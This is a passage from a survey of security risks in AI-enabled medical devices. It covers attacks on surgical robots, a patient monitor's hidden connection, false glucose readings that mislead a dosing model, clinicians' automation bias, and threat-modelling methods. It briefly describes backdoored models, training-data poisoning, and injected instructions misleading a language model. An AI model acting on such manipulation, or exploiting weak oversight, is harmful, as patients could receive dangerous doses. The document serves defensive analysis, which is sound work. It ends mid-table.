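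Some volunteers learned to compensate for the disruption when moving blocks, a task in which mistakes matter little, but a surgeon who overshoots by a few millimetres may not get a second attempt.

The attack on the emergency stop needed the least effort. The robot was built to halt if it received an unsafe command, so a single bad message could stop it. The team could then keep the operator from restarting it. The safety check worked as designed each time, but the robot should have discarded the message as a forgery. The robot therefore has to authenticate messages before it checks them for safety, or anyone who can reach the network can stop an operation.

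Naked Security, a security company's blog, reports that Bonaci and colleagues proposed encryption against all attacks except man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker relays messages between the two ends. The exception makes sense if neither end proves its identity, because the attacker can then set up one encrypted connection with the surgeon and another with the robot. The team also doubted that encrypting a heavy video stream would always be feasible. Naked Security replied that the commands at least must be encrypted, which seems right, since a thousand 100-byte commands a second take only 0.8 megabits per second, while uncompressed high-definition video takes about 1,500. The concern about video is also weaker now that ordinary video calls are encrypted.

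### Predicting what a command will do

Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, attacked the same kind of robot from inside its control system. Their attack detected when the operation had reached a critical point and only then injected harmful commands, which got past the robot's safety checks and could make an arm jump suddenly or halt the robot during surgery. Protecting the network link would not have stopped this attack, because the surgeon's messages were genuine when they reached the robot.

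Their defence used a model of the robot's dynamics to calculate the physical effect of each command before the motors carried it out. A much simplified version, for an instrument moving in a straight line, is

predicted movement = speed × *t* + ½ × (force ÷ mass) × *t*².

Suppose the moving parts have a mass of 0.5 kg, the instrument is at rest, and the software predicts movement over the next 10 milliseconds. A force of 1 newton would move the instrument 0.1 mm, and a force of 50 newtons would move it 5 mm. If the limit is 1 mm, the software blocks the larger command. A fixed limit on force would be cruder because the distance moved also depends on the instrument's speed. If the instrument were already moving at 150 mm a second, the 1-newton command would bring the predicted movement to 1.6 mm, which is over the limit.

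In tests on the Raven II, Alemzadeh and colleagues detected and stopped malicious commands before they took effect, with an average accuracy of 90%. That is a good result for 2016, but the average does not separate missed attacks from false alarms. False alarms would have to be extremely rare, because a robot that checks 500 commands a second would interrupt the surgeon every two seconds if it wrongly rejected only 0.1% of them.

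A model of the arm also has no information about the patient, so it can predict that an instrument will move 0.8 mm but not whether an artery is in the way. Only the surgeon, or a check against the surgeon's original command, would catch a slow harmful movement that stays under the limit. The check also has to come after the last point at which an attacker could change a command. GlucOS does this by inspecting its driver's messages on their way to the pump.

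The Illinois team later planned to combine these predictions with signs of unusual network activity to detect attacks sooner, according to slides published by SoS-VO (2016), a security research network. The problem remains open enough that *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) addresses it again on the same robot.

### Telesurgery on shared networks

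In 2001, a surgeon in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a leased private line, showing for the first time that remote surgery was feasible. An attacker would have needed access to that line. Surgeons have since reported remote procedures on the prostate, the stomach and the heart's arteries. Jin and colleagues write that recent studies have moved to commercial 5G and fibre, because leased lines cost too much to use widely and do not reach many rural areas.

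Remote surgery lets more patients benefit, but it sends the surgeon's commands over networks that other people also use. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers were able to intercept a surgeon's commands because the protocol did not authenticate them. The return path is just as exposed, and altered video can mislead both a learned policy and the surgeon supervising it.

Most robotic surgery still takes place with the surgeon and patient in the same room. There, the surgeon can look at the patient directly and staff can move the robot away by hand. A remote surgeon depends on people at the bedside for both, so a voice line to the operating room is a valuable safeguard if it uses a different network connection from the robot.

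### A patient monitor with a hidden connection

On January 30, 2025, two US agencies warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000, a bedside monitor that displays a patient's vital signs. Contec is based in Hebei, China, and other companies sell the monitor under their own names. Epsimed, for example, sells it as the MN-120. The trade columnist Phil Englert says the monitor came on the market around 2005.

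The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found that a Contec patient monitor tries to connect to a fixed internet address, bypassing the hospital's network settings. Whoever controls that address could replace files on the monitor. The monitor also leaks patient data, and a memory flaw could let an attacker run their own code. The Hacker News' *Critical Backdoor in Contec* (2025) reports that an anonymous researcher alerted the agency, and that the hidden connection scored 7.7 out of 10 for severity. The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) warned that an unauthorized person might control the monitor remotely. The FDA knew of no related incidents, injuries or deaths, according to The Record's *FDA, CISA warn of backdoor in popular patient monitor*.

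CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* calls the function a backdoor, meaning a hidden way into the device, unlike the trained backdoors in learned policies. CISA argued that the function did not resemble a normal software update because it neither checked the files nor recorded which version was installed. The address belonged to a university, not a medical company.

A few days later, researchers at the security company Claroty agreed that the connection was dangerous but concluded that it was more likely an insecure design than a deliberate backdoor. They pointed out that the monitor's manual openly lists the same address and tells hospitals to assign it to their own central monitoring server. In their view, the manufacturer had carelessly used a public address for equipment that should have stayed on an internal network.

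The address appears in a manual, which fits Claroty's explanation better because people who plant a backdoor don't usually document its address. This does not prove good intentions, and code alone rarely can. Intent matters a great deal to a hospital deciding whether to trust the company's other products, but much less to a patient, because an outsider could exploit the flaw whether or not it was deliberate.

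Suppose a patient with sepsis is receiving a vasopressor to keep mean blood pressure at about 65 mmHg. The true pressure is 50, but the monitor shows 80. The nurse may reduce the drug even though the patient's pressure is already too low. An alarm set to sound below 60 won't sound if it uses the same false value. CISA similarly warned that a malfunctioning monitor could lead staff to respond wrongly to vital signs.

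A false display can also lead the supervisor to override a controller that is working properly. If the display shows a blood pressure of 80 but the controller gets the true value of 50 from a separate sensor, the controller will order more vasopressor. The nurse may see this as a dangerous mistake and override it. A manual cuff reading would show that the display is wrong, if the nurse thought to take one.

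Nobody has shown that an attacker did any of this to a patient through a Contec monitor. The evidence comes from an analysis of the monitor's software, and it is enough to justify disconnecting the device. The FDA advised hospitals to use the monitor only at the bedside with its network connections off, and to stop using it if they depended on remote monitoring. The drawback of disconnecting it is that staff at a central station no longer see the patient's vital signs or alarms.

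### A false alarm that stopped insulin

In November 2026, the FDA announced a recall of certain Tandem Mobi insulin pumps and classified it as the most serious type. The pumps could falsely detect a blockage in the flow of insulin, sound an alarm and suspend delivery until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28, according to Newsroom America's summary of the agency's announcement, *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps Over False Occlusion Alarms* (2026).

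This was a fault, not an attack, but it shows how a protective stop can do harm. When a tube is blocked, the patient is already getting little or no insulin, so suspending delivery does little further harm and may even prevent a sudden dose when the blockage clears. But when the alarm is false, the suspension itself causes the loss of insulin that the alarm is meant to detect.

If each missed hour of background insulin eventually raises glucose by 50 mg/dL, missing four hours would raise a patient's glucose from 120 to about 320 mg/dL. Insulin from earlier doses delays the rise, which makes the problem easier to miss at first. Pump users normally take no long-acting insulin, so a long interruption can also lead to ketoacidosis.

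The number of injuries cannot be converted to a rate because the summary omits how many pumps were affected and how long each suspension lasted. The absence of reported deaths is reassuring. It is probably due in part to people who noticed the alarm, restarted the pump or injected insulin, and a parent who slept through the alarm could not have helped.

Earlier problems involving the parts of Tandem pumps that alert the user could also stop insulin delivery. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* describes Mobi pumps that could wrongly detect a motor failure, apparently in the motor that vibrates to alert the user. The error stopped both insulin delivery and communication with the pump. According to MedTech Dive, Tandem had reported four serious injuries by early November. A separate FDA notice says faulty speaker wiring in Tandem's t:slim X2 could also stop insulin delivery.

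Background insulin at the usual rate is often safer for several hours than none, although there is some reason to stop a pump that cannot sound an alarm. GlucOS falls back to the usual rate when it detects a bad pump driver. After a blockage alarm, a pump might similarly test the flow again and resume by itself if the tube is clear, but designers would have to weigh this against the risk of delivering a built-up dose. Whatever they choose, they should assume that an attacker may try to trigger the stop, as Bonaci and colleagues did with the Raven II.

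### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many false alarms respond more slowly, turn the volume down or stop responding. This is called alarm fatigue, and even an accurate detector can cause it if the danger is rare. Suppose a pump checks for a blockage every five minutes and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks, or about nine times a month. If the patient has one real blockage in that time, about 90% of the alarms are false.

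Hospitals have the same problem on a larger scale. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reported 187 audible alarms per bed per day in the intensive care units of one US hospital. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms reviewed, 88.8% were false.

An attacker could set off false alarms for a few nights, then cause a harmful dose once the patient has silenced the phone. Authentication would stop forged alarm messages, but not genuine alarms triggered by a forged glucose reading.

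Predictive alerts can add to the problem because they warn about lows that may never come. One reasonable compromise is to reserve a distinct sound for the few alarms that need immediate action, and to let a second person, such as a parent or the nurse in charge, see when alarms are repeatedly silenced.

### Do doctors stop dangerous advice?

A supervisor who receives every message intact still has to recognize a bad decision. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this with 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward. A mannequin represented a patient with sepsis, a researcher played the nurse, and a screen showed advice on fluid and vasopressor doses. The team wrote the advice themselves and used no real AI system.

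Each doctor saw six patients. For each patient, the doctor chose doses, looked at a recommendation and then chose again. The doctor also said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended doses automatically, a task very close to supervising a learned controller. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two called for far too much or too little of one or both drugs.

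| Response | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor asked for a second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

The paper's abstract puts rejection of unsafe advice at 92%, but this includes doctors who did not stop the advice themselves but asked for a senior opinion. A senior colleague, if available, would probably have caught the error in those cases. If only the doctors who stopped the advice themselves are counted as rejecting it, about 13 of the 76 dangerous recommendations would have gone ahead.

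Because doctors also stop 29% of safe recommendations, an attack could go undetected. Suppose an attacker corrupts 10 of every 1,000 recommendations. At these rates, doctors would stop about eight of the corrupted ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. Total stops would rise from 290 to 295, so a hospital that tracked only how often doctors overruled the system would not notice the attack.

The doctors also worked under easier conditions than they would face in a real attack. The unsafe doses were extreme, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge may have made them easier to reject. The doctors had no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. They had also committed to a dose before seeing the advice, so they could compare the two. A supervisor watching a controller make hundreds of decisions usually has no such number in mind.

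Less extreme errors could be very hard to spot, because doctors disagree widely about how to treat sepsis. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analyses 19 doctors with usable eye-tracking data. Their first choices of fluid dose differed from the group's average by a mean of 217 ml an hour, and their vasopressor doses varied by an average of 0.04 micrograms per kilogram per minute. An attacker who shifted the fluid advice by 200 ml an hour would therefore produce a recommendation no more unusual than a typical colleague's.

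### Where the doctors looked

The eye-tracking glasses recorded an average of 962 looks at the AI screen when the advice was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe. The doctors evidently noticed something odd. But their attention to the explanations beside the advice did not clearly increase, and they did not go back to the patient's chart or vital signs to find out what was wrong.

Nagendran and colleagues studied so few doctors that they could easily have missed a real difference in attention to the explanations. They also found no link between how useful doctors rated an explanation and how much those doctors looked at it. Manufacturers should therefore be wary of relying on users' opinions to show that explanations make a system safer.

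Explanations are a doubtful defence against an attacker. If the attacker controls the screen, they can write a persuasive explanation for the false dose. If they have corrupted the patient data, an accurate explanation will describe how the system got from those data to the wrong answer. The chart, the mannequin and the separate monitor provided independent evidence, but the doctors failed to revisit them.

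Festor and colleagues also had the nurse try up to three times to change each doctor's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, agreed to let it go ahead. The low number is encouraging, although the nurse followed a script and had no real authority. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%, so access to a colleague may be one of the more useful protections for less experienced staff.

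### When wrong advice looks plausible

Radiologists did much worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct readings with right advice | Correct readings with wrong advice |
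|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This pattern is called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The results probably differ so much from those in the sepsis study because a wrong mammogram category can seem reasonable, whereas a huge vasopressor dose does not. The ten correct suggestions at the start also closely resemble how an attacker would behave, leaving a system alone until its users trust it.

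*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice. It also reports that people defer more to a machine when its answer is harder to check. This is a concern for sepsis dosing, where even experts cannot say what the right dose was.

Newer trials have used language models, which can give reasons for their answers. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), a model's suggestions improved diagnosis by less experienced doctors but not by specialists. When the model's responses were biased, the benefit shrank markedly, and having the model reason further did not restore it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested spoken suggestions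 given to doctors while they were still questioning the patient, and also found signs of overreliance.

These are studies of diagnosis, and none involved an attacker or a controller that was already treating someone. They still give reason to doubt that a clinician is a dependable final safeguard when the error is moderate and the system is usually right. The sepsis study suggests a simple improvement in which clinicians write down their own dose before they see the machine's, at least for a random sample of decisions. A hospital could also insert a few known errors, under conditions where they could not reach a patient, and measure how many its staff catch.

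## Mapping the attack surface of a connected glucose system

A device that depends on other companies' parts is hard to check for weak points before it reaches patients. DreaMed Advisor Pro, an authorized diabetes app, accepts readings from any approved fingerstick meter and from nine models of continuous glucose monitor. It also needs a phone and an internet connection. The developer cannot test every combination, and patients often connect the parts themselves.

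Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) based a case study on this app in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*. The company keeps its learning method secret, so the team attacked a published neural network that does a similar job, predicting a patient's glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead.

### An attack on predicted glucose

The attacker in the study wants the app to predict high glucose when the patient's glucose is normal or low, so that it recommends too much insulin. The attacker can change the readings the glucose monitor sends by Bluetooth, and can read but not change the meals, insulin doses and fingerstick results on the phone. The attacker does not know the network's structure or parameters.

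The team used recorded data from six people with type 1 diabetes. They assumed, based on earlier research, that an attacker could break into a Bluetooth link, but did not test this themselves. Software searched for false readings, no higher than the highest value in the data, that would push the model's prediction over 125 mg/dL for a fasting patient or 180 mg/dL after a meal. The search must compare the predictions from different false readings, so a real attacker would need to query the model or build a substitute.

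The table shows how often the attack succeeded, from the most resistant patient to the most vulnerable.

| True glucose | Predicted high while fasting | Predicted high after a meal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 67.4–100% | 44.2–97.9% |
| Low | 72.4–100% | 28.0–100% |

These rates count wrong labels, but some errors matter much more than others. If a fasting patient's true glucose is 120 mg/dL and the network predicts 126, the attack counts as a success. That error is smaller than the network's typical error without an attack, about 18 mg/dL. If one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, it would add only 0.12 units to the dose. But if a patient's glucose is below 70 after a meal and the network predicts more than 180, the error is over 110 mg/dL, which would add more than 2.2 units. This attack worked every time for one patient.

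Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that the more resistant patients had richer records, which gave them better models, but with six patients this is only a guess. The experiment also stopped at the prediction, without calculating a dose or including a pump, a shield or a person who might have questioned the result.

### Why separate ratings fall short

The team then examined the methods manufacturers can use to assess such risks and found them all inadequate for connected systems. Their main objection is that most rate each part by itself.

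Suppose a glucose meter has a flaw that lets an attacker change its readings, and the phone has a flaw that only lets the attacker read its data. That data includes meal times and recent doses, which help the attacker choose false readings that the app will accept as plausible. The phone's flaw looks minor when rated separately, but it makes the meter's flaw more dangerous.

Elnawawy and colleagues also had more specific criticisms:

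- Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list how each component could fail, does not follow a fault through the system to the model's prediction.
- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a loss of service the same rating in an insulin system as on a website, where the result may be only lost sales.
- DREAD, a rating method from Microsoft, does not explain how a flaw in one part endangers the others.
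- STRIDE, also from Microsoft, puts every way of altering a glucose reading under the same heading, "tampering".
- The FDA guidance they examined concentrated on connections to computer networks, so it could miss radio interference with a meter that has no such connection.

The objection to separate ratings is convincing. The criticism of STRIDE is weaker, because an analyst using it can include the meter and the phone. The easiest way to judge how much STRIDE can find is to try it.

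### STRIDE with a shield, a pump and a supervisor

STRIDE stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst first diagrams how data move through a system and marks the trust boundaries, where data pass between parts with different owners or rights. The analyst then looks for each kind of threat.

To make the system in the study complete, suppose the app controls an insulin pump that has a safety shield inside it. The learned model runs on the company's server, and a parent follows the patient's glucose on a second phone. The data then flow as follows:

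1. The sensor sends a reading to the patient's phone by Bluetooth. **Boundary:** sensor to phone.
2. The patient enters meals and any insulin injected by hand. **Boundary:** person to phone.
3. The phone sends the readings and entries to the server. **Boundary:** phone to internet.
4. The model returns a proposed dose. **Boundary:** internet to phone.
5. The phone sends the proposed dose and the latest reading to the pump. **Boundary:** phone to pump.
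6. The shield checks the dose against its limits and the pump's delivery record, then passes a permitted dose to the motor. This flow stays inside the pump.
7. The pump reports its deliveries and alarms to the phone. **Boundary:** pump to phone.
8. The patient's phone shows the readings, doses and alarms, and the server passes them to the parent's phone. **Boundary:** internet to a second phone.
9. The company trains new versions of the model on stored patient records and installs them on the server. **Boundary:** development to live treatment.

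The table gives one threat for each category.

| Category | Threat in this system | Effect on treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing, or using a false identity | Another transmitter passes itself off as the patient's sensor | The model doses for readings that are not the patient's |
| Tampering, or changing data | Someone raises the readings on their way to the server | The model proposes too much insulin |
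| Repudiation, or being able to deny an action | The records cannot show who ordered a dose | Investigators cannot find the cause, so the harm may happen again |
| Information disclosure | An outsider reads the patient's meal and sleep times | None directly, but an attacker can choose a better moment |
| Denial of service | Someone blocks the link between phone and pump | The pump misses a command to stop insulin |
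| Elevation of privilege, or gaining extra rights | A person allowed only to view data gains the right to change the shield's limits | The shield permits a larger dose |

STRIDE works well as a checklist because it leads an analyst to consider the parent's phone and the dose records, which a study of the model alone would leave out. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) applies STRIDE to human supervision, with an eye-imaging system as the example.

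The map of the attack surface depends heavily on where the analyst draws the trust boundaries. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) divides a healthcare system built around a language model into eight trust zones and assumes that data moving within a zone are safe. If an analyst made the same assumption here and put the shield and the motor in one zone, the flow between them would not be examined further. GlucOS takes a better approach and treats the pump driver and the dosing model as untrusted, even though both run inside its own app.

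STRIDE also gives little indication of severity. Raising a reading counts as tampering whether it happens between the sensor and the phone or between the phone and the server, but in the second case the shield and the patient's screen still receive the true reading. An analyst has to follow the treatment as well as the data to see why this difference matters.

### STPA-Sec: from harm back to its causes

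Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in how the parts of a system control one another. STPA-Sec extends it to deliberate attacks. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, describe five steps. The analyst identifies unacceptable losses, the hazards that could lead to them, the system's control actions, the circumstances that make an action unsafe, and the constraints that would prevent the harm.

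For the glucose system, the main losses are the patient's injury or death and the loss of a treatment the patient depends on. Three hazards could lead to these losses: the patient may have more active insulin than their body can safely handle, the patient may have too little insulin for many hours, or the supervisor may have false information.

The control actions include raising, lowering, suspending and resuming insulin, and sounding an alarm. An action can be unsafe in four ways:

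- **The system takes it when it is dangerous.** The pump raises insulin while glucose is falling.
- **The system fails to take it when the patient needs it.** The pump does not suspend insulin as glucose approaches 70 mg/dL.
- **The timing is wrong.** A dose for a meal arrives two hours late, when glucose is already coming down.
- **It lasts too long or ends too soon.** The pump stays suspended all night after one false low.

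### Raising insulin while glucose is falling

This action is sometimes safe. A patient whose glucose has just begun to fall from 300 mg/dL may still need more insulin, and so may someone about to eat. The analyst therefore has to specify when the action is unsafe, which here is when the patient's true glucose is falling and the insulin already active is enough to take it below 70 mg/dL.

Suppose the target is 110 mg/dL, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the patient's true glucose is 115. The patient took too much insulin for dinner, and 1 unit is still active. Without any change in delivery, glucose will fall to about 65. The simple formula gives (115 − 110) ÷ 50 − 1 = −0.9 units, so the controller should withhold background insulin.

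If the controller receives a reading of 195 instead, the formula gives (195 − 110) ÷ 50 − 1 = 0.7 units. The extra insulin lowers glucose by another 35 mg/dL, to about 30, which could kill the patient.

The same unsafe action can have several causes, and each calls for a different constraint.

| Cause | Constraint |
|---|---|
| The phone receives a reading of 195 instead of 115 | If recorded food and insulin cannot explain a rise, require a fingerstick test before giving extra insulin |
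| The app has lost the record of the dinner dose | Calculate active insulin from the pump's own delivery record |
| The model responds badly to true readings, because the input is unusual or someone planted a backdoor | Limit how far the model can exceed a simple controller |
| Someone changes the command on its way to the pump | Reject commands that fail authentication |
| A dose that was right 40 minutes ago arrives late | Reject commands older than five minutes |
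| Someone has raised the shield's limit | Require a clinician to approve the new limit |
| The parent sees 195 on the screen and sees no reason to intervene | Give the parent access to a measurement from a separate device |

Several of these causes can occur without an attacker. A faulty sensor can report 195, and a poor connection can delay a command, so the same analysis covers accidents.

The shield helps if someone changes the reading only between the phone and the server. It still receives the true reading of 115, so it can forecast 115 − 50 − 35 = 30 mg/dL and block the dose. If the false reading enters between the sensor and the phone, the shield receives 195 and forecasts 195 − 50 − 35 = 110 mg/dL. That is exactly on target, so it allows the same dose.

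The rules Zhou and colleagues used for their insulin monitors would not have caught this case even with true readings. They forbid an increase in insulin when glucose is below target and falling, but this patient is still 5 mg/dL above target. A constraint based on where glucose is heading is safer than one based only on its current level.

A fingerstick requirement can delay treatment when a glucose rise is real. If the patient is asleep, the pump will withhold correction doses until someone does the test. The designer would need to limit how long the pump waits before it wakes somebody.

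### How separate weaknesses combine

An attack tree starts with the attacker's goal and breaks it into the conditions that would make it possible. An AND branch requires every condition below it, and an OR branch requires only one. Nagaraja and Bahsi give model poisoning as an example of an AND branch, because the attacker needs access to the training data, a model that the company still retrains, and weak checks on new data.

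For a pump that raises insulin while glucose is falling, a small tree has three conditions joined by AND:

- **The model proposes too much insulin.** Any one of these is enough:
  - The readings change between sensor and phone.
  - The readings change between phone and server.
  - The model contains a backdoor, and its trigger is present.
- **The shield allows the dose.** Either of these is enough:
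  - The shield receives false readings.
  - Someone has raised its limit.
- **Nobody intervenes in time.** Either of these is enough:
  - The screens show false readings.
  - The patient is asleep and the parent's alarm is off.

An attacker who changes readings between the phone and the server meets only the first condition for the overdose. They also need a raised limit and a night when nobody will respond. Reading the patient's data would tell the attacker which night to choose, but the tree does not include that ability.

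An attacker who changes readings between the sensor and the phone meets all three conditions at once, because the model, the shield and the screens use the same value. If, for illustration, each condition has a 10% chance of being met and the three are independent, the chance of meeting them all is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. If one false reading meets all three, the chance is 1 in 10. This hundredfold difference is a good reason not to treat safeguards that share a sensor as independent.

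An independent fingerstick test adds a fourth condition, which the false sensor reading does not meet. It therefore closes off the easiest path.

Nagaraja and Bahsi then score each risk by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. They base the likelihood on the easiest path. In their system, a misdiagnosis of a critical illness scores 4 × 5 = 20 out of 25, mainly because an outsider could insert misleading instructions into the language model's input. The scores are their own judgments, which they planned to ask doctors and security specialists to check. The trees seem more useful than the scores, since a designer can disagree with a branch and change it.

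### Tools that build the analysis from public data

An analysis like this takes days of expert work, and new software flaws keep appearing. Mitra and colleagues assembled tools to speed up the work. The tools draw on manufacturers' filings with the FDA, reports of recalls and injuries, published research, and CVE, a public list of known software vulnerabilities. Language models then help connect a vulnerability to its possible effect on a patient. Older STPA programs either covered only accidental failures or left analysts to supply the security knowledge.

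*SAM*, a 2024 paper by Hallajiyan, Dharmalingam and colleagues, describes one of these tools. The tool starts with a template of a medical device that uses machine learning, based on 20 authorized products. The template includes a patient, a sensor, a learned controller, an interface such as a phone, an actuator such as a pump, and a medical practitioner. Analysts add or remove parts to match their device.

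For d-Nav, the authorized insulin-dosing program, the team identified six possible points of attack:

- the glucose meter
- the wireless link from the meter to its cloud server
- the link from that server to the learned controller
- the wireless link between the phone and the controller
- the phone app's connection to a database
- the phone's operating system

The tool then prompted a language model to describe how a known vulnerability could lead to a wrong dose. In one scenario per device, the researchers judged 90% to 96% of the steps correct for d-Nav, depending on the language model, and 84% to 92% for a program that measures bone density. An analyst still has to supply the hazard and the unsafe action, so the tool automates only part of STPA-Sec.

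The percentages are also compatible with serious misunderstandings. Model inversion is a way to extract private information from a model, but in the published d-Nav example, the language model Llama 3 describes it as a way to make the controller give a wrong dose. False glucose readings could still cause a wrong dose, so the conclusion is plausible, but a manufacturer that followed the explanation might spend money on the wrong defence.

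*SAM*'s template does not include a safety shield, and the tool generates scenarios whether or not the device has safeguards. This is reasonable for a first search, but a long list of scenarios does not show that a device is unsafe, because the analyst has yet to check which ones its shield would stop.

### How accurate are the tools?

SAMD, the newest version, automates more of the work. Hallajiyan and colleagues tested it in 2026 on d-Nav and four other authorized products, which assess bone density, eye disease, embryos, and pulse and breathing.

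| Task | Result across five devices |
|---|---|
| Find the technologies named in the documents | 30 of 30 |
| Select vulnerabilities that could allow false data | 36 of 57 selections correct (63.2%) |
| Write a correct attack scenario | 95.3%, averaged over the devices |

The perfect score for technologies covers only what manufacturers had published. The documents for d-Nav did not describe its firmware, hardware or resistance to radio interference, so SAMD could not identify weaknesses in those areas. A manufacturer using its own records should get a more complete analysis.

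Only four of the nine vulnerabilities that SAMD selected for d-Nav were relevant. False alarms waste an analyst's time, but missed vulnerabilities are worse. The researchers checked 22 of the 108 vulnerabilities that SAMD had rejected and found none that it should have kept. This is encouraging, though a sample of that size could miss about a dozen relevant ones.

A larger gap comes earlier in the process, when SAMD retrieves only the ten newest CVE entries for each technology, whereas the 2024 tool had found 593 for d-Nav's wireless link. Of the 36 relevant vulnerabilities, 35 dated from 2025. Medical equipment often runs old software, and Elnawawy and colleagues cite an eye camera sold with a Windows 7 computer. On such equipment, an old vulnerability may be the most important one.

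The 95.3% figure also calls for caution. Two other language models judged the scenarios, and a scenario counted as correct only if both accepted every step. Four devices scored 100%, while the eye-disease program got 13 of 17 scenarios right (76.5%). The overall figure is the average of these five scores, so the embryo program's single scenario counts as much as all 17 eye-disease scenarios. Counting every scenario equally gives 32 of 36, or 89%.

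Those 36 scenarios also used only vulnerabilities that people had already confirmed as relevant. Without that check, SAMD would have written 57 scenarios, 21 of them based on irrelevant vulnerabilities. At most 32 of the 57, or 56%, would have been both relevant and correct. These numbers support Hallajiyan and colleagues' recommendation of a final human review.

SAMD still saves considerable time, cutting an estimated 5.5 hours of manual work for the eye-disease program to about three minutes. The tests used GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026. A newer model would probably write better scenarios, but it could not make up for information that a manufacturer has not disclosed.

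A companion tool searches for published attacks on the learning method itself. Dharmalingam and Mitra (2024), in *MedAIScout*, tested it on five imaging products and found relevant papers for four. The public documents for four of the five products did not reveal the learning method, so the tool searched by the device's purpose and type of data instead. Some matches were loose. One paper listed as an attack actually proposed a more secure way to process images, and the tool described it as "not directly applicable".

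Finding no published attacks on a device does not mean that it is safe. *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes research on the security of healthcare AI as highly unbalanced, so some kinds of device will have many published attacks and others almost none.

### What each method finds and misses

Three weaknesses in the glucose system are a sensor that gives wrong readings when the patient lies on it, a phone that reveals meal times, and a shield that relies on the same readings as the model.

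STPA-Sec is the most likely to identify the sensor problem because the analyst looks for every cause of a wrong dose. STRIDE covers deliberate threats, so an analyst could complete the table without considering the patient's sleeping position.

An analyst using STRIDE would easily find the phone, because STRIDE has a category for information disclosure. An analyst using STPA-Sec could overlook it, because reading meal times does not itself change a dose. SAMD would exclude it, because its instructions rule out vulnerabilities that only disclose information or only interrupt service. Yet Elnawawy and colleagues had singled out read-only access as a risk that rises sharply when combined with another flaw. SAMD examines one vulnerability at a time, so it cannot find such combinations. Excluding interrupted service is also unsuitable for insulin pumps, where a blocked command can be as harmful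 as a false one.

The shared readings are easiest to spot in an attack tree, where the same false value appears under all three conditions. But an analyst has to think of the attacker's goal before building the tree, so a tree for an insulin overdose will not show an attack that withholds insulin until the patient develops ketoacidosis.

A sensible order would be to use STPA-Sec first to identify the dangerous actions, then STRIDE to check every data flow for ways to cause them, and then attack trees for the few outcomes that could kill. The automated tools can then keep the list of software vulnerabilities current. Nobody seems to have tested this order against any other. Hallajiyan and colleagues compared the features of SAMD and older programs but did not run them on the same device, so no measurements show which method finds the most real weaknesses.

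### Placing the threats in two public catalogues

Shared names for threats help hospitals, manufacturers and researchers recognize when they are dealing with the same one. MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage.

Reading a pump's manual to learn its dosing method falls under reconnaissance. Computing false glucose readings that mislead a model is evasion, and altering stored patient records is a way to poison its training data. A backdoored model from an outside company is a supply-chain compromise. Harm to the patient falls under impact. Dharmalingam and Mitra followed ATLAS's advice on which public documents and research to search.

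*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. It also classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. A "grey-box" attacker knows only part of the system, such as its published dosing equations but not its parameters.

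The attack by Elnawawy and colleagues is black-box evasion. Poisoned rewards and backdoors are poisoning attacks, and model inversion is a privacy attack. Distinguishing these types of attack would have exposed the mistake in the d-Nav scenario.

Some of the most dangerous threats in the glucose system fit neither catalogue well. Adding 60 mg/dL to every reading, for example, would cause even a perfect controller to give the wrong dose. Attackers may also change pump commands or silence alarms without involving the model. A manufacturer that checked only a list of attacks on AI could miss these threats.

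The classification below covers the whole system. "Knowledge" means what the attacker must know about the learned model, and the last column lists the person or component with the best chance of noticing the attack.

| Channel | Stage of life | Attacker's knowledge | Effect on treatment | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
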